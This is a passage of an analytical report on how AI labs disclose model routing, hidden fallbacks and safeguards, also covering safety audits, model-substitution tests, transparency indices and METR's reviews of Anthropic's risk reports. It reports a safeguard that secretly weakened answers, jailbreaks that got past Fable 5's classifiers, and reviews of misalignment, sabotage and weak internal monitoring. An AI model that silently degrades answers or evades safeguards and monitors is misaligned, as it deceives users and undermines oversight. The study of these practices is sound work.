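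The surviving passage is in the part on model welfare. Anthropic writes that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with signs of distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs. During development, Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the main ones before launch.

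Anthropic had consulted its own models about a measure it didn't plan to disclose to the customers it affected. It could probably have predicted the reaction by asking a few outside researchers how they would feel about hidden weakening. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also prefers the visible version but still has some concerns.

Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but did not think it had fully repaired the damage to trust. Willison welcomed the visible notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. On a later help page covering Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic says it intends fallbacks triggered by its checks to be visible. It blocks some requests with no fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

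### Was disclosure in the card enough?

The Fable 5 card was effective in one sense. Anthropic disclosed an unpopular practice on the day it began, outsiders found the paragraph almost immediately, and the company changed course. Without the card, the practice might have continued for much longer. ChatGPT and Codex users had discovered switches because another model's name appeared in technical data. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 itself wrote the answer, so users would have had no other name to find. An engineer who received a poor plan for a training run would probably have blamed the model or their own prompt.

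Anthropic deserves credit for revealing something it could probably have kept secret. The sentence in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex was so general that users had to work out from their logs what it meant in practice. Anthropic was more explicit and faced the bigger backlash, so a lab could draw the unfortunate lesson that vague wording is safer. Critics who want labs to keep disclosing these practices should distinguish between a company that hides a practice from everyone and one that publishes it but fails to tell the people affected.

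But publication in a card doesn't give those people what they need, because most customers never open one. Even people who read the cards closely miss things. Willison, who had written about many such documents, learned of OpenAI's October addendum on sensitive conversations only through its later addendum for GPT-5.1.

Even a researcher who knew about the hidden safeguard couldn't have told whether it had affected a particular answer. If Fable 5 failed to fix some software for training a model, the model might have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic might have weakened the answer. The same doubt would apply to every disappointing answer on a related subject, including the great majority that the safeguard had not weakened. Disclosing a safeguard in general terms without telling users when it is applied can therefore reduce trust even among people it doesn't affect.

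Customers also have money at stake, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models at launch. A customer who sees a notice can decide whether to keep paying for it, try another company's model or ask for a correction. Without a notice, the customer may spend days testing bad advice from a weakened answer, and those tests could cost far more than the answer.

Supporters of hidden safeguards could reply that this uncertainty is what makes the safeguards work against a company that is breaking the rules. That may justify silence towards a known attacker, but Anthropic was relying on fallible software to decide who was building a frontier model. The argument is also weaker for ordinary questions about AI development than for an imminent attack, because Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was.

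I would therefore treat the two kinds of disclosure separately, because a system card lets reviewers and regulators judge whether a practice is acceptable, while a notice lets users decide what to do with a particular answer. Anthropic disclosed its policy in a card but withheld the notice, so "undisclosed" is the wrong word for the policy, though the criticism was still justified.

A notice alone isn't enough either. The ChatGPT user who saw that GPT-5 had answered still didn't know why, and a message under one answer can't show how often such switches happen.

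### What the cases cannot show

Nobody can estimate from these cases how common unannounced switching is, because they include only practices that became known. Two became known through technical data that most users never see, and the third because the lab admitted it. If a company weakened answers without changing the model's name or disclosing it, outsiders might never find out.

The companies' own estimates don't fill this gap. OpenAI gave no number, only the phrase "very small portion." Anthropic's 0.03% was an estimate for one safeguard at launch, and the company replaced that safeguard within days. Neither estimate covers practices that the companies haven't described.

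User reports can also be wrong in the other direction. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a ChatGPT user claims that GPT-5.4 had written every response since April 29, even though they had selected GPT-5.5. OpenAI's support staff passed the complaint to a specialist team, but the exchange doesn't establish a cause. The cause could have been deliberate routing, a fault in one account or a wrong label.

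A model can also get worse without any switch. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on February 4. A user who complained in January about worse answers could have been right about the decline but wrong to blame another model. The cause of slow responses can also be unclear. One early user of GPT-5.3-Codex found it about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy demand on launch day. The post doesn't show whether the cause was demand or a switch to GPT-5.2.

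The three cases also don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic behave worse than other labs. Their products have many technically skilled users, who check logs and read system cards. OpenAI's software also recorded the name of the model that answered, which made its switches easier to prove. A lab that kept such information out of its logs and published a shorter card might have fewer known cases only because people had less evidence to find.

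## Tests of the system that users receive

Most safety scores in Anthropic's system cards come from tests of the model alone, without classifiers or fallback. Since June 2026, the company has also run some of its behavioural audits with both enabled, and outside evaluators have scored Fable 5 as customers receive it. These tests rely on the software to report when it switches models. Detecting a switch that a lab hasn't disclosed is much harder.

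### Anthropic's audits with safeguards on

The main audit in the June card tested the bare Mythos 5. Anthropic then ran a smaller audit on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each behind the misuse classifiers that screened customers' requests in early June. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over. The investigator, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, could take up to 50 actions per investigation and used only scenarios designed to draw out misuse. Anthropic ran about 440 investigations on each model, typically with many conversations in each investigation.

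Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. Fallback happened in over half of the transcripts, so Opus 4.8 wrote many of the answers. The result therefore applies to the combined system, and the test doesn't show how much Fable 5, the classifiers and Opus 4.8 each contributed. The test also didn't cover problems unrelated to misuse, such as reporting unfinished work as finished.

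In July, Anthropic ran a similar test for Opus 5, with about 1,000 investigations per model. Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8. The full system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures. For example, it was more willing to help with cyberattacks, though still less willing than earlier models.

Anthropic found the same pattern in September, in about 720 investigations per model. Flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5. The comparison model, Mythos 5.1, had the same classifiers except those for cyber, and they could stop the model but not switch to another one. Because the two systems differed in their classifiers as well as their fallback, the effect of fallback is hard to isolate.

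The September test also used only conversations, and the investigator made up any tool results. But the main audit of Mythos 5.1, with about 4,100 investigations, included sessions with real tools on isolated computers. Anthropic therefore didn't test fallback when one model takes over a coding job that another has half finished, which is where it might cause the most trouble.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra have no comparable audit of a system that switches between models.

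### How fallback can be safer and less aligned

Opus 5's safety score got worse when Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback, which passed requests to Opus 4.8, a slightly less aligned model that behaved no better than Opus 5 on almost every measure. Opus 4.8 is also much less capable, but when scores are this low, the audit mostly measures how willing a model is to help with something harmful, not how useful its help would be.

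In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of its attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Suppose attackers ask for a working browser attack 1,000 times, and that Opus 5 complies 10 times and Opus 4.8 complies 20 times (the 10 and 20 are invented). At the test's success rates, Opus 5 would produce about five working attacks and Opus 4.8 about two, even though Opus 4.8 complies twice as often.

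Anthropic believes that the full system is safer and harder to exploit than Opus 5 alone. This is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because it doesn't measure how severe the harm would be.

The argument is also limited to misuse. If a nurse's harmless question about a toxin triggers a classifier, the nurse gets a less capable model that is also slightly more likely to behave badly. The regressions were small, so the loss of ability probably matters more to most users. Still, a lab that tested only the bare model would miss this harm from false alarms.

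### Scores from a model most customers can't use

Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off, so the published scores can be far from what a subscriber gets.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working attacks | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw and got at least partial control of memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a full attack, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
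| CyberGym: reproduced a known flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 takes over flagged cyber tasks, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for Fable 5 customers. The difference between the columns is very large for the Firefox test and small for CyberGym.

Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would match Opus 4.8 and didn't publish cyber scores for Fable 5 in the card. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Opus 4.8 could in principle take over work that is better than its own. For the launch post, Anthropic ran cyber tests in which Fable 5 was blocked instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress. This suggests that Fable 5 usually gets little done before a flag, but the tests didn't cover what happens when Opus 4.8 continues the work.

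Those launch tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a new jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably complete long tasks before the release. An ordinary user therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's cyber ability, but a skilled attacker may get somewhat more.

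Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks in two competitions. The private one used Fable 5, but the public one used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, so some of the evidence on Fable 5's robustness comes from a different model.

A card's wording can also make it unclear which system a lab tested. Anthropic writes in the introduction to the Opus 5 card that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless otherwise specified. But it reports the audit with classifiers and fallback as a separate test, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its alignment tests without external classifiers. "Safeguards" in the introduction probably means the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model.

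### What outside evaluators measured

Because Anthropic's API blocks flagged requests to Fable 5 by default, outside evaluators had to decide how to count the missing answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compares their choices. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, turned on fallback and published a blended score. Vals AI, another evaluator, published two sets of scores, one with fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

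Without fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index hardly changed, going from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th. With fallback, Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered almost 38% of all the questions.

The higher score shows what a developer gets after turning on fallback, and the lower score shows what the API delivers by default. Neither measures how much science Fable 5's underlying model knows.

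Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same comparison for the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 tasks involved fallback. Counting these as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, which means that 16 of the 23 succeeded after the switch to a fallback model.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those that went to Opus 4.8. The evaluators had to search the logs for switches between the models, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch as a separate event and not in the answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8. Fallback didn't necessarily cause the gap, since the classifiers picked out tasks on particular subjects, and those tasks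 may have been harder.

Switches can also come late in a job. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's own biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. At the median, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words) before such a refusal. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that users don't lose this work. A tester who checks only the first response would miss these refusals.

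The system that users receive can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, the restored version had a new cyber classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. It scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over it had shrunk by roughly half.

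Mercor blames the classifier, which is plausible because Fable 5's scores on professional services tasks hardly changed. The same comparison also shows how quickly a score measured with safeguards on can go out of date, so an evaluator should record the test date and fallback settings as well as the model's name.

### Rates per request, per session and per organisation

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, based on early data from all kinds of use. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a higher fallback rate in its own tests, mostly because of science questions. Fallback rates in other tests were much higher still.

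| Who measured it | What they counted | Share with a fallback or flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | Sessions | Less than 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of attempted misuse | More than half |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench runs | 99% |

These rates don't contradict one another. They come from different requests, and the evaluators also counted different things.

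A session might contain a single question or hundreds of requests from a coding agent. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a 5% fallback rate per session means something different for a chat than for an eight-hour autonomous job. Suppose each request independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier. The chance of fallback is then 0.1% for a session with one request, about 5% for a session with 50, and about 39% for a job with 500.

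Real requests aren't independent. A project on viruses, for example, produces many questions about viruses. Some long jobs will therefore trigger a classifier repeatedly and others never will, so the average trigger rate across all sessions is a poor forecast for either group.

A rate per organisation shows how concentrated the effect is. Anthropic estimated the share of organisations affected by its hidden safeguard in June, as well as the share of traffic. Its launch figures for visible fallback give only a rate per session, "less than 5%". That single figure doesn't show that a laboratory should expect far more switches than a law firm.

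In the June misuse test, Anthropic reported block rates per turn, per branch and per investigation. The investigator could start a new branch by going back and trying a different approach. Publishing block rates for customers per request and per session, broken down by subject, would give them a much better idea of what to expect.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes the clearest published change in fallback rates, an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Fable 5 should now answer most everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5.

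For every 100 biology-related fallbacks before the update, about 15 should remain. The total number of fallbacks would fall by a smaller percentage. If 4% of sessions had a fallback and biology caused half of those fallbacks, the update would reduce the total to about 2.3% of sessions. The 85% reduction also combines false alarms that disappeared with requests that Anthropic decided to allow, and a biologist would want separate figures for each.

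Anthropic tested whether Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers caught harmful requests and whether they blocked legitimate ones. The classifiers caught essentially all the examples in a set of harmful requests. To check for false alarms, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive work from real cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of this work than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5. The second test is essential because a classifier that blocked everything would pass the first.

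### Identifying a model from its answers

If the software doesn't report a switch to another model, a tester has only the answers as evidence. Asking a chatbot which model it is is unreliable, because it may repeat a name from its system prompt or training data.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test of whether a paid service is running the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If both are running the same model, answers from different sources should resemble each other about as closely as answers from the same source. The test measures the difference between these two levels of similarity and estimates how often chance alone would produce one that large.

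The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration the researchers tried, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of the 31 combinations of service and model, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

This doesn't prove that 11 customers were getting a cheaper model, because compressing a model to save memory, adding a watermark or training it further can also change its answers. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but outsiders can't run their own copy of Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

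*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well tests detect model substitution when a provider tries to hide it. Tests based only on text had trouble detecting compressed versions of the same model and substitutions made for only some requests. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token work better, but many services don't reveal those probabilities. The researchers suggest secure hardware that could prove which model ran.

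*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They audited three, and the models failed almost half of the identity tests. This is good evidence of a problem with resellers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic substitutes models in its own products.

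These methods work better for an unannounced fallback than for hidden degradation, because a tester can collect comparison answers from Opus 4.8 but not from a deliberately weakened Fable 5.

Model switches and restrictions are hard to find if they affect only certain subjects or accounts. A test with history questions won't reveal a switch that happens only for virology, and a test from a new account won't reveal a restriction that applies only to accounts a lab considers risky, such as the stricter limits OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra.

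### How many requests a tester would need

Suppose a tester wants to find a safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests, Anthropic's estimate for its original hidden safeguard. If the tester sends *n* requests that are a random sample of all traffic, the chance of triggering it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 10,000. On average, three of those requests would trigger the safeguard.

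Generating 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $500 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, plus a little for the questions. Recognising the three weakened answers among them is much harder. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers would produce about 100 false alarms, so even if it caught all three weakened answers, they would make up only about 3% of the flagged answers.

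Researchers are much more likely to trigger a safeguard if they know which subjects it targets. If half of all requests about software for training large models triggered the safeguard, five such requests would have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. Anthropic listed the kinds of work it was targeting in the June card, so researchers could have written suitable requests without having to guess the subject.

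Testers would still have needed to detect the difference. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes a task 80% of the time, the weakened version completes it 60% of the time, and every request on the subject is affected. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), a tester would need about 80 attempts each with and without the safeguard. If the weakened version succeeds 78% of the time, the tester would need about 6,500 attempts each way.

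A tester with only customer access can't turn the safeguard off to collect attempts without it. The tester could use similar tasks on other subjects, but a difference in difficulty might then look like deliberate weakening. An auditor with access to the lab's logs could avoid these problems by counting the requests that triggered the safeguard.

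## Outside scores and reviews of lab disclosure

Few outsiders can see a lab's logs, so most outside assessments start with what the lab publishes. Some researchers grade those documents against a list of topics. METR, which also tested Mythos 5 for the June card, has examined whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same lab.

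### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people start using the models.

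Part of the drop from 58 to 40 may come from stricter criteria. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, reports that the researchers added new indicators and raised the bar for several others. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and two of those four came last. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much any one company's disclosure got worse.

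IBM's score is for Granite 3.3, which is not a frontier model. Five companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The scores of the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because a company that writes its own report can point the graders to a sentence they might have missed.

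The index doesn't measure how well labs disclose the switching described in earlier sections, because its OpenAI entry covers o3 and its Anthropic entry covers Claude 4, both released before GPT-5's router and Fable 5's fallback.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

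Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

Small differences in these grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The seven graders used their own weights, so a slightly different panel could easily have given it a C+.

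Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing. Only two of the ten indicators in this area concern technical documents, though its name suggests it is the area most relevant to system cards. Those two are whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it publishes a specification of how its models should behave. On five others, companies earn marks for joining or reporting under voluntary schemes, endorsing a statement on superintelligence, or answering the institute's own survey. The institute also organised the superintelligence statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

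None of the 37 indicators is about routing or fallback, so Anthropic's B+ is not evidence that it tells users which model answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The July grades therefore don't reflect the hidden safeguard, the visible fallback that replaced it, or the apology. OpenAI's two cases of switching without reliable notice fell within the evidence period, but no indicator directly covers that kind of event.

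### The AI Transparency Atlas

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) tries to automate their work. Its software searches the web for public documents about a model and gives the results to three language models. They each judge whether the information on a topic is detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides the grade. Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

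The score gives 25% of its weight to safety evaluations, 20% to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15% to training data. The paper describes 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. None of them covers routing, fallback or notices to users. The closest items are the model's version, its dependencies and a general item on risk mitigation.

The biggest gap was in reporting on deceptive behaviour. This item is worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points (74%). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

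A majority vote corrects a mistake by one grader but not one that all three make. Language models may score a document too highly if it covers a topic fluently but with little evidence. They can also grade only what the search finds, so a low score may mean that a lab put the information in an unusual place.

Mamirov and colleagues analyzed 100 model cards on Hugging Face, along with documents for five frontier models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 of these names. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

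The same problem would affect a search for fallback. Searching for "routing" or "fallback" could easily miss the disclosure in Anthropic's September card, which often calls a fallback a "block", or in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which mentions switching only in the middle of two lists.

### How xAI got both 80% and an F

All three schemes graded xAI, the company that makes Grok, and their results are hard to reconcile at first sight.

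| | Transparency Index | AI Transparency Atlas | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| What it grades | Disclosure about one flagship model | Completeness of public documents | A company's safety practices and disclosure |
| Who scored | University researchers | Three language models | Seven experts |
| xAI's result | 14 out of 100 | 80% | F (0.65) |
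| Highest result | IBM, 95 out of 100 | About 80%, shared by several labs | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) |

The Atlas and the AI Safety Index differ mainly in what they reward. The Atlas gives a lab points for publishing detailed text on a topic. According to Mamirov and colleagues, xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks, and its data and training. The scoring gives all of these considerable weight.

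The AI Safety Index panel looked at what xAI does about the risks and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no tests of whether the model could automate AI research, and no procedure connecting a dangerous result to a decision about release. These findings would not lower xAI's score in the Atlas, which has no items on safety staff, automated research or release decisions.

The panel gave xAI a D even for information sharing. One reason may be that xAI didn't return the institute's survey, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did.

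xAI's low score in the Transparency Index is easier to explain, because the Index graded Grok 3, for which the Future of Life Institute had found no card in 2025. The documents for Grok 4.1 came later, so xAI may really have improved in between. The Transparency Index also covers data and computing power much more than the Atlas does.

The experts' F is a better guide than the Atlas's 80% to whether a lab takes safety seriously. The Atlas rates xAI level with Anthropic, while the experts grade them two full points apart. A high Atlas score mainly shows that a lab's documentation includes something on most of the listed topics. This is useful to know, but it doesn't distinguish a careful lab from one that only writes a thorough document.

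### What a completeness score misses

Completeness scores give a lab credit for making a statement, whether or not it is true. For sixteen days, the summary of Anthropic's June card gave the wrong rating for alignment risk. The card would have received the same completeness score before and after the correction, because it included a rating both times. The misprinted speedup in the Sonnet 4.6 card would also have received full credit.

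Such a score also doesn't measure whether the disclosed practice is good. The original June card explained that Fable 5 would secretly give weaker answers about building frontier models. A grader would probably have marked that passage as detailed under a heading like "risk mitigation". That would be a fair judgement of the document, but it wouldn't help a researcher who received a weakened answer.

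Indices could add indicators on switching. The six facts a customer needs, from what triggers a switch to which configuration the lab tested, would work well as separate items. Even then, a lab that kept its router completely secret would lose only the few points those items carried. If they were worth four out of 100, the lab could still score 96.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, sets out the details labs should report about their tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a lab should explain what a test measures, which version of the model it tested and with which safeguards, how well people do on the same test, and how the result affected its decisions. Labs can fill in a three-page template,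 and outsiders can use the same criteria to grade a report.

Anthropic reported the model's score, a human average and the configuration it tested, so its virology result from June does fairly well by these criteria. STREAM's questions about versions and safeguards are also relevant to fallback, because a lab that answers them tells readers that a score for Mythos 5 may not apply to Fable 5. But the standard covers tests of dangerous capabilities, so it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT displays a message when it switches models.

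A lab could follow STREAM perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from its results. Someone has to check the lab's reasoning to find that kind of error.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one part of the August risk report. The three METR researchers worked only from the report's internal version, without wider access to the company's data, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

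In that part of the report, Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. Others concern the harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about and the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

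METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe (both numbers are invented). The overall risk is 0.2%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the second number to 50%, the risk becomes 10%, even though the chance of misalignment is the same. A case that depends on weak capabilities stops holding as models improve, and they are improving quickly.

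METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's risk assessment but found the evidence on one of the most important points inadequate. An index would not have shown this problem. It would have recorded that Anthropic published an assessment with a clear conclusion, a long argument and a section on limitations.

The review also includes a judgment that METR could not have made from the public report alone. Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models, partly by having software examine activity after the fact. The public report has an appendix on this monitoring, but Anthropic withheld some examples that METR read in the internal version. Those examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

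Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring works could help someone evade it. But leaving them out made the safeguards look better than they did in the full text. METR also had only what Anthropic had chosen to write down internally, so it could judge whether the stated facts supported the conclusion but not whether they were complete.

### More access and more redactions

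METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times in 2026, with different levels of access.

In March, METR read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in some places.

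METR was more critical in May. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to make similar changes in the public version (METR, 2026). A review like this can lead to the correction of a particular argument, which an index published once or twice a year is unlikely to do.

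Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team does. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto their published risk analysis.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

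In June, Anthropic called its acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling. METR, an outsider with good access, found the question closer than a reader of the June card would have expected. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in June, because the company changed the threshold for automated research in August and the data changed too.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

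In October, METR saw little beyond the report, and readers could see its whole review. METR saw far more in November, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from the version readers got. The November conclusions are probably better informed, though outsiders have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. The redactions matter more because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

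METR encountered a milder version of this problem in a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

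Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* tracked how far 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. The nonprofit warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it says can't create the trust and accountability that public information can.

### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

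In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and named METR as one suitable evaluator.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small for the job, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

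METR's record since then is fairly good evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. It rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in May, published its criticism of the misalignment section in October, and published its doubts about the research threshold in November.

The objection about authority is stronger, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator after a bad report. Anthropic also held a veto over the October review. Such a veto creates a selection problem, because the public can read only the reviews that a company allows to be published. Anthropic's new terms remove the veto but still let it decide what counts as confidential.

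METR's published reviews of Anthropic cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not what customers see when a classifier flags their request. METR's staff might be able to use their new access to check the published fallback rates and find out whether any safeguard still weakens answers without notifying the customer.

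## What labs promised or the law required, and what they published

Outside reviewers need a lab's consent, but labs are less free to decide whether to publish anything with a new model, because they have been making public promises about this since 2023. Since January 1, 2026, California law has required part of what they promised.

### What the labs promised

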